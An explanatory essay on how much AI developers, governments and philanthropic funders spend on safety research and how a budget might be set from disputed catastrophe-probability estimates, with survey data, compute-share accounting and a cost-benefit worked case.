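# How much of AI development spending should go to safety when the risk is disputed

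## The budget decision and the disputed risk estimates

AI safety research is work meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes methods for training a system to follow its developers' intentions, tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring of systems in use. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for it alongside capability research, which is work to make their systems more capable. Both use the same researchers and the same compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. People disagree about which work counts as safety research, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and a better product.

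Any developer that does research has a safety budget, even if it is zero and unwritten. The right amount depends partly on how much harm AI might do, and experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Who decides, and what they decide

A laboratory's management divides money, staff and compute between safety and everything else. A government pays for research and its own testing bodies, and can also require companies to spend on safety. A philanthropic funder weighs AI safety against malaria, pandemics and its other causes. These funders do not face the same losses. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave the main responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but judged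 users and the general public to be most exposed. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to spend less on safety than the public would want.

Each of these bodies has three separate decisions to make: how much to spend on safety in total, what share of development spending that should be, and when to spend it. The safety share is safety spending divided by a stated total, such as research compute or all research money. A company that keeps its share at 10% while its research budget doubles also doubles its safety spending, but it may be no better protected if the new systems are more dangerous. A philanthropic funder has no development budget, so it mostly has to decide the total. Timing matters because money spent now goes to studying today's models, while money held back could go to studying later ones whose dangers are easier to see. However, money held back cannot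 help prevent a catastrophe that happens before it is spent.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known or measurable, from uncertainty, where they are not. A fire insurer with decades of claims data faces risk. Economists now often use "ambiguity" when the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, as in a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls.

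Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model that connects actions to outcomes, or on the value of the outcomes. This definition follows *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy. AI catastrophe meets all three conditions, because experts disagree about how likely it is, about how it would come about and what would prevent it, and about how to value a loss that might include all future generations.

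A single probability hides much of the uncertainty about a risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Someone pressed for a single number might say one in three, based on the visible faces. All three answers are reasonable, and they differ because the hidden faces are unknown, which is separate from the randomness of the throw.

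Lohn then splits an expert's opinion into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which add up to one. An expert who assigns them 0.25, 0.75 and 0 reports a probability of 25%. So does an expert who assigns them 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because the ratio of the first two numbers is the same. The second expert has almost no evidence either way, but someone setting a budget who hears only "25%" cannot tell the two experts apart.

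### The spread of estimates

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Random subsets of respondents saw different wordings of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

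From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to persuade, and neither changed the other's views much.

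Three more exercises followed. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the Grace question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 AI models from 33 developers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

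| Who answered | Event and period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| 661 other AI researchers | The same, through human inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 19.4% | Grace and colleagues |
| 655 other AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Grace and colleagues |
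| Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% | Tournament, in Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% | Tournament, in Grace and colleagues |
| 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 | Mean 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median between 40 and 60% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
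| 241 AI models | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 10% | Kauk |

The second row describes one way the event in the first row could happen, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median is twice as high. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one wording. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, fairly stresses in its *FAQ* that the medians stay at 5% or 10% however the question is put. For a budget, though, the difference between 5% and 10% can double the expected loss (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size). In the first row, using the mean instead of the median would triple the expected loss, because a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up.

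Lay people are far more sensitive to wording. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a related study in which college graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. The graduates gave much lower answers when the question included examples of the odds of rare events.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. The Harvard audience gave a median about ten times that of the AI researchers. The pollsters attributed the gap mostly to who attends such an event, and also to small changes in the question and two years of AI progress. Estimates vary even more among specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks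 it is effectively zero. Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree, and found that many highly skilled ones knew little about the core ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses Field's results to describe two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that may escape control.

The respondents are also answering about different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and something wider to others. The 21.5% figure in the Delphi study is compatible with a very low probability of extinction, because $100 billion in losses is enough to count. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% threshold.

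The AI models' estimates varied far less than people's do, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models were trained on human writing that includes these same debates, so it may reflect the numbers repeated most often.

### Why past data cannot settle the dispute

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the relevant size, so we can't estimate the risk from how often such catastrophes have happened. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating from smaller harms, as analysts have done with deaths from terrorism. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend. Extrapolating from them anyway would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would be based on current AI, while the concern is about later systems.

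Waiting does not do much to settle the disagreement either. Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe over the next ten years at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, a hundred times higher. A decade without catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% on the first view and 90% on the second. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely to be right would, after such a decade, give the first a probability of about 53% and the second about 47%.

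Past forecasting accuracy so far offers little guidance on whose risk estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. AI reached it that month. This is some reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, although faster progress does not necessarily mean greater danger. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

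Estimates of very small risks are also hard to check statistically. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with two imaginary forecasters. F always reports the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk, perhaps by a factor of thousands. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard measure of forecasting skill, F's average advantage is roughly one ten-thousandth of a point, far smaller than the ordinary scatter in scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that F is better. A track record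 therefore cannot show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million.

### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a trusted model, or by appealing to judgement. Insurers can use past events to estimate the risk of car accidents. Astronomers come close to having a trusted model for asteroids, because they can use physics and thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. AI extinction has no similar past events and no such model, so forecasters have to rely on judgement that has no track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that imposes burdens on people owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess doesn't qualify. They also suspect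 that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are the ones who go into AI research. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) makes a similar complaint about an estimate by the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Shendruk argues that such a figure sounds like a measurement but has no data behind it.

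Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only public policy. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a laboratory's management and a philanthropic funder. They most want to block restrictions on AI development, but they clearly also object to a large public safety budget. They warn that, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify raising government spending on it by orders of magnitude. They want governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

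The usual reply is that any budget implies a judgement about the risk. A government that declines to spend more because nobody can defend a probability has still chosen the smaller budget. If it wants to keep total expected costs down, that choice makes sense only when the probability is below the break-even probability, above which the larger budget is worth its extra cost. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if the risk can't be known, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

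The reply makes the question easier, because a budget-setter only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not whether it is 0.4% or 7%. But it does not make the estimates more reliable. The threshold gives no information about which side of it the true probability lies on, and it shifts with every assumption about the size of the loss and what the money would achieve. The reply also exposes a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which sets aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk on the ground that those who would restrict other people's freedom carry the burden of proof. Someone dividing a research budget has to consider those reasons too, because underestimating the risk and overestimating it both lead to misspent money.

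### The worked case

The following case is invented. Its figures are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and none of them is an estimate.

AI developers together spend $100 billion a year on research, or $1 trillion over ten years. One catastrophe is possible in that time, and it would kill 10 million people. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $100 trillion. The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, the total that people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one death on average. Three camps of experts put the ten-year probability of the catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. A single decision-maker, who counts the whole loss no matter who bears it, must choose what share of the spending goes to safety from four options and keep to it for the decade.

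| Safety share | Cost over ten years | Part of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 0% |
| 5% | $50 billion | 10% |
| 20% | $200 billion | 30% |
| 33% | $330 billion | 40% |

The camps' probabilities assume that developers spend nothing on safety. Real surveys seldom set such a baseline, and another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that anyone could, because making a system do what its owner wants is part of ordinary product development. If 20% of development spending went to safety, the camp that began at 10% would expect a 7% chance of catastrophe, and the camp that began at 0.1% would expect 0.07%. The case ignores discounting, so a dollar or a death in the tenth year counts as much as one in the first.

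The case is easier than the real decision in one respect, because the camps agree on the size of the loss and on what safety spending achieves. They dispute only the probability, so they face ambiguity rather than deep uncertainty in the full sense. The survey figures also don't apply directly to this case. Ten million deaths is ten times the threshold in the Delphi study but far short of extinction, and ten years is longer than that study's horizon but much shorter than the tournament's.

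Returns to safety spending fall as its share of the budget rises. The first $50 billion removes 10 percentage points of the original risk, or 2 points for every $10 billion. Raising the share from 5% to 20% removes about 1.3 points for every $10 billion, and raising it from 20% to 33% removes about 0.8.

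## Counting what labs and governments spend on safety now

The worked case offers safety shares of 0, 5, 20 and 33% without defining what the percentage measures. Calculating the share for a real developer requires deciding what counts as safety spending, what total to divide it by, and how to classify work that makes a model both safer and more capable. These choices can make the share several times larger without any change in what the company does.

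### Building a safety share

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI companies to disclose how they use their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of such a disclosure. Serving customers takes 19% of the company's compute, and safeguard classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, take 4%. Capability research takes 64% and other research 4%, while 7% sits idle. (Rounding presumably accounts for the missing 2%.)

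Suppose that all of the "other research" is safety research. Suppose also, going beyond the original example, that 10 of the 64 points of capability research are mixed work, which improves safety and capability together. The same company can then report any of these shares:

| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (4 points) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Safety research (4) | Research compute (68) | 6% |
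| Safety research and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers (8) | Research compute and classifiers (72) | 11% |
| Safety research and mixed work (14) | Research compute (68) | 21% |

Which row to use depends on the question. Classifiers protect the public from today's models, so they belong in a count of present protection. They do little to prepare for more dangerous models, so someone measuring preparation would leave them out and divide by research compute, which safety and capability research compete for.

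Work that mixes safety and capabilities affects the count most, and it does not clearly belong in either category. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases as capability research. They want a definition that regulators could use to limit capability compute, and a company under such a limit would have a strong incentive to relabel its work as safety. They would therefore rather misclassify some harmless work than let through work that speeds up AI progress. They reject the simplest such rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capability work, because it would leave companies no compute for safety work.

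That rule is sensible for enforcing a limit, but it gives a low estimate of how much safety work a company does. An outsider comparing companies would do better with two figures, one that excludes mixed work and one that includes it. In the example, these are 6% and 21%, and most of the disagreement about whether the company spends "enough" could arise because people have different figures in mind.

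### Anthropic's week in July 2026

The best real figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which estimates that about 6% of the company's AI research compute went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. According to a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic did not count mixed work as safety research and left out the compute that runs its safeguard classifiers. The 6% therefore corresponds to the second row of the table, and Anthropic calls the estimate conservative.

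News reports differ on what another figure from the same week, 12%, measures. According to 凤凰网, it is safety's share of AI-driven research, meaning research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. If so, safety's share of the remaining research must have been below 6%. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), 12% is the share of all research compute used by AI-driven research, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety. The Chinese report is much more detailed, which is some reason to prefer its reading. Both reports give the 6% figure, which matters more for a budget.

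One week is a short sample because large training runs start and stop, so the same company with the same policy could record a noticeably different share a month later. Anthropic also reported the figure itself, although it plans to let outside evaluators monitor it. It chose to track compute partly because outsiders can check it, and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants third-party auditors to verify regular reports of this kind from every leading developer.

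### Compute, staff, money and papers

Compute is easy to verify, but it can be a poor measure of effort on safety. Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A researcher who reads transcripts for signs of deception or designs a test for dangerous abilities may use little compute but a lot of time.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how much the measures can differ. It employs 1,000 researchers, 200 of them on safety, at $1 million each, and spends $2 billion on research compute. Each capability researcher uses four times as much compute as each safety researcher. The laboratory publishes most of its safety work but keeps most of its capability work secret.

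| Unit | Safety | Capability | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $118 million | $1,882 million | 6% |
| Money (salaries and compute) | $318 million | $2,682 million | 11% |
| Staff | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Papers published | 100 | 50 | 67% |

A company that uses 6% of its compute for safety, as Anthropic does, could therefore have a fifth of its researchers working on safety, or 6% if every researcher uses the same amount of compute. An outsider cannot tell which is true without staff numbers.

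Money is the natural unit for comparing safety with other uses of a budget, but estimating safety spending from published figures takes some guesswork. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, along with revenue of $16.286 billion. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27 to 38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. If all the rest went to research, and 6% of that to safety, Anthropic spent roughly $330 million to $390 million on safety compute in six months, or about 4% of its compute expense and a little over 2% of its revenue. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it applies a 6% share from one week to the six months before it and counts internal uses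 such as office work as research. It also leaves out the salaries of safety staff.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Compute still matters to safety researchers, as the history of the best-known commitment shows. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

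The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only compute secured "to date". Suppose OpenAI had one unit of compute a year in 2023 and its capacity then doubled annually, to two, four and eight units. A fifth of the original capacity is 0.2 units a year, which is 20% of the total in the first year, 2.5% in the fourth and 5.3% over all four years. Real growth may have been faster. Gan reports that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

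OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year, when Sutskever and Leike left, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. This evidence is testimony from former insiders and unnamed sources, not usage records. There was little else to check, because OpenAI's announcement had set no yearly schedule and named no auditor.

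The pledge is therefore evidence that an announced share can differ greatly from the share researchers receive, but we can't learn from it what happens when a leading developer spends 20% on safety.

### Counting people and publications

Counting staff avoids the problem of training runs that use a lot of compute, but the result depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that departures had cut the number to about 16. This count would miss any safety work that continued in other teams. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people across the field worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. McAleese added up the staff of known safety organisations and teams, so the estimate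 misses people who do similar work under another name.

Publications are easier to count. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used an AI model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. OpenAI's safety share was rising, and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Anthropic's was clearly falling, which surprised Finke given the company's reputation.

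Readers soon found that part of the fall occurred because Finke's program had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety work. This omission made the safety share too low. Another commenter raised a more basic objection, that leading developers publish little of the research that improves their main models, which makes the share too high. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share without showing any neglect of safety. Finke acknowledged that the analysis's biggest fault was counting every publication equally, since a blog post may represent a week's work or a year's.

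A better search would find the missing blog but not unpublished research, so even a complete count of papers could not show how a company divides its effort.

### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices, not their spending. For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Every company did worst on existential safety, which covers loss of control over very capable systems.

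The reviewers relied largely on public documents and on a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. None of the three companies with failing grades responded to the survey, so a low grade may partly reflect missing survey answers. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own controls. Several panel members were known for their concern about advanced AI, and different reviewers might have graded more leniently.

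The index contains no spending figures, but it is a useful check on those that exist. A company could devote a large share of its compute to safety research and still release a model before the research was ready. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, a change that would not appear in a budget figure.

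### Governments and philanthropic funders

Public bodies that test or oversee AI operate on a smaller scale. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research, reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025. In the United States, Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 for what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission, so its costs are hard to separate. In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety.

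Governments have put more into developing AI. The UK announced up to £500 million for a unit that backs domestic AI companies. The US National Science Foundation says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI research. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

These sums cover different periods and purposes, and some of the science foundation's grants pay for safety research, so dividing one set of figures by the other would not give a proper safety share. The American gap is still about seventyfold. The British gap is much narrower, because five years of the institute's funding at the 2025 rate would come to £330 million. However, the UK also pays for supercomputers that AI developers can use. A small testing budget doesn't have to mean a weak policy, because a government can also make companies pay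 for safety work.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research in a single call for proposals. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience" combined. The foundation did not specify in the announcement how it would divide the money between the two, so the amount for safety was unclear.

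If the rough estimate for Anthropic is anywhere near right, the company spends several times as much on safety compute alone as the UK institute spends on everything. Most of the money for AI safety probably comes from developers, so it matters a lot whether they have good reasons to spend the right amount.

### Whether present spending is a guide to the right amount

Someone who has to set a safety budget but trusts no estimate of the chance of catastrophe might copy the leading companies, which know their systems better than outsiders do. Copying would be reasonable for many kinds of spending. An airline unsure how much to spend on maintenance can learn from its competitors, because airlines that spent too little have had accidents and suffered the consequences.

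No AI developer has yet had a catastrophe to learn from, so no one has corrected their safety share through experience in the same way. Copying current spending shares also ignores the dispute over the risk. In the worked case, someone copying Anthropic's 6% would choose the closest option, 5%, whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% or 10%.

Developers who weigh only their own losses will tend to spend too little on safety even if they judge the risk correctly, because they ignore the harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality. The worked case shows how large the gap could be. At the middle camp's probability of 1%, a 5% safety share costs $50 billion over the decade and removes a tenth of the risk, or 0.1 percentage points. For the public, that reduction is worth 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion, which is twice the cost. If the developers are together worth $5 trillion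 and the catastrophe would destroy them completely, the same reduction saves them an expected $5 billion, a tenth of the cost. Making them liable for the damage would help only up to a point, since they could not pay more than they own.

A company that publishes safety research pays for all of the work but receives only part of the benefit. A method for detecting deception in one company's models, for example, may work equally well in a competitor's, and everyone is safer if the company publishes it.

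Competition between developers adds to this, because moving compute to safety research slows capability research. Gan models a laboratory that uses half its compute for capability research and would normally take 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts. In this model, the speed of research depends on the square root of the compute it receives, so a small cut slows it relatively little. Moving 10 percentage points of compute from capability to safety research delays the more capable AI by about 1.3 months. A company with a year's lead would still be well ahead after that delay. But if two companies were level, the one that moved the compute would fall behind, so each might refuse to go first even if both would prefer that they both moved it.

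Some evidence suggests that developers think this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He reads it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself. A share filing has to warn investors about competition, so it may overstate the danger from rivals. But the weakened pause commitments in the AI Safety Index support the same reading, and four companies made similar changes.

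However, a race does not fully explain a low safety share. A developer can also take compute for safety research from its customers, which leaves every capability date unchanged in Gan's model. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can move between research and customers. Moving compute away from customers would reduce sales, and the company needs that revenue to buy more chips. But it could do more safety research without immediately giving up its place in the race.

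These arguments suggest that developers spend less on safety than the public would want, given the developers' own beliefs about the risk. But the share they spend now is not a strict minimum for the right share, because they may overestimate the risk. A company that bears a twentieth of the loss but overestimates its probability twentyfold has the same incentive to spend as a public body that knows the true probability. Some of what companies call safety spending also earns money, and they would spend that part even if they thought a catastrophe was impossible.

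### When customers pay for safety

Customers who dislike unreliable products give developers a reason to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

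The provider first chooses how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much extra safety training to pay for, and competes with the other agencies for customers. An agency's cost per unit of sales is *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*, where *N* is the effective amount of safety training data. Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* scales the penalty for imperfect training, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces that penalty. Safety training therefore lowers an agency's costs, but each additional batch of data helps less than the one before.

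With two agencies and the provider's fees held fixed, agency 1 sells an amount proportional to

*q*₁ = (2 − *γ* − 2*c*₁ + *γc*₂) / ((2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*)),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two agencies' unit costs and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. Its profit, before paying for its own safety training, is the size of the market times *q*₁ squared. Take a market of size 1,000, *γ* = 0.5, and unit costs of 0.5 for both agencies. Each then earns 40. If agency 1 uses safety training to bring its cost down to 0.4, its profit rises to 64.2 while its competitor's falls to 34.8. Agency 1 has gained 24.2, but the two together have gained only 19.0, because some of its gain came from taking the other's customers. It would pay up to 24.2 for the training, while a single owner of both agencies would pay no more than 19.0.

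This is why Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the businesses using a model to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The finding differs from the usual account of racing, in which competition reduces safety, because an unsafe chatbot costs the agency money directly, so safety helps it compete.

The provider is less able to benefit from its safety training, which helps all the agencies at once but earns the provider only what it can bargain for in fees. If an improvement raises the agencies' profits by 40 and bargaining gives the provider half, the provider will spend at most 20 on it. Tsoy concludes that the provider may invest too little, both for the industry's profit and for the welfare of the market as a whole. An extension of the model that makes the provider liable for accidents gives similar results.

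Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are providers in this sense when they sell other businesses access to their models. When they sell a chatbot directly to the public, they are closer to the travel agencies and have more reason to prevent embarrassing mistakes. Tsoy's model covers only these lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. A customer can leave a company whose chatbot gives bad advice, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm don't choose between suppliers on the basis of that risk. Customer demand may therefore support a good deal of spending on reliability but very little on preventing a catastrophe, and a single figure for safety's share of spending can include both.

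Tsoy also looks at legal minimum levels of safety. These raise safety investment whether they apply to the provider or to the businesses that use its model. Strict minimums also reduce profits, and could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

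## Calculating a budget from expected losses

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on road barriers and clean air, and the same method can be used to set a safety budget for AI. An analyst estimates how much of the expected loss each possible budget would prevent, then picks the budget for which that amount exceeds the cost by the most.

### Net benefits in the worked case

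The catastrophe in the worked case would cost $100 trillion. The middle camp puts its probability at 1%, which makes the expected loss $1 trillion. A 20% safety share removes 30% of the risk, so it prevents $300 billion of that loss. It costs $200 billion, which leaves a net benefit of $100 billion. The same sum for every camp and share gives these net benefits, in billions of dollars:

| Safety share | Probability 0.1% | Probability 1% | Probability 10% |
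|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −40 | 50 | 950 |
| 20% | −170 | 100 | 2,800 |
| 33% | −290 | 70 | 3,670 |

The camp with the lowest probability estimate would spend nothing on safety, the middle camp would spend 20% of the AI development budget, and the highest camp would spend 33%. Their disagreement about the probability is enough to produce this full range.

The break-even probability for each step up is the extra cost divided by the extra loss that the step would prevent if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. Going from 0 to 5% costs $50 billion and prevents a tenth of a $100 trillion loss, or $10 trillion, so it is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%. Going from 5 to 20% costs another $150 billion and prevents another $20 trillion, for a break-even of 0.75%. The break-even for the last step, from 20 to 33%, is 1.3%. Someone who is sure that the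 probability is above 1.3% does not need a more exact estimate, because 33% is the best option whether the probability is 2% or 10%.

A decision-maker could also average the camps' estimates. Equal weights give a probability of 3.7%, well above the last threshold, with nearly all of it coming from the 10% estimate. Even someone who gave the highest estimate a weight of one eighth and the lowest the rest would still choose to spend 33% on safety. People who disagree about the probability will probably disagree about the weights too.

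The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people instead of 10 million, the loss would be 800 times larger and every break-even probability would be 800 times lower. The first step would then break even at a probability of about 1 in 160,000, and even the camp with the lowest risk estimate would choose 33%.

### What $10 million per death means

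The worked example sets the value of a statistical life at $10 million. This figure could arise if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. The results vary a good deal. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, cite research on American soldiers whose decisions to re-enlist implied only $3 million to $4 million.

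Martin and Pindyck define the value formally as

VSL = (*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)) / ((1 − *p*)*u*′(*w*) + *pv*′(*w*)).

In this formula, *w* is a person's wealth and *p* is the chance of dying. The person's wellbeing if alive is *u*(*w*), and *v*(*w*) is the value of the same wealth if the person dies and it passes to others. The value of one more dollar is *u*′ in the first case and *v*′ in the second. The numerator is the loss from dying, and dividing by the denominator converts that loss into dollars. Richer people have a higher VSL, partly because an extra dollar matters less to them. The worked example applies an American figure to all 10 million deaths, although people in poorer countries would pay less to avoid the same risk.

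### The trade between consumption and survival

The best-known attempt to calculate an AI safety budget from expected losses is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). It begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones acknowledges that nobody showed 4% was the right amount, so the comparison is only suggestive.

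The value of a statistical life gives a firmer starting point. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person, or 5 to 6% of GDP a year if spread over twenty years. But this is the most people would pay to remove the risk entirely, which may not be possible at any budget. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a different model and finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to make AI safe, even on risk estimates from the very bottom of the expert range. This is also an estimate of what safety would be worth, and spending that much may not achieve it.

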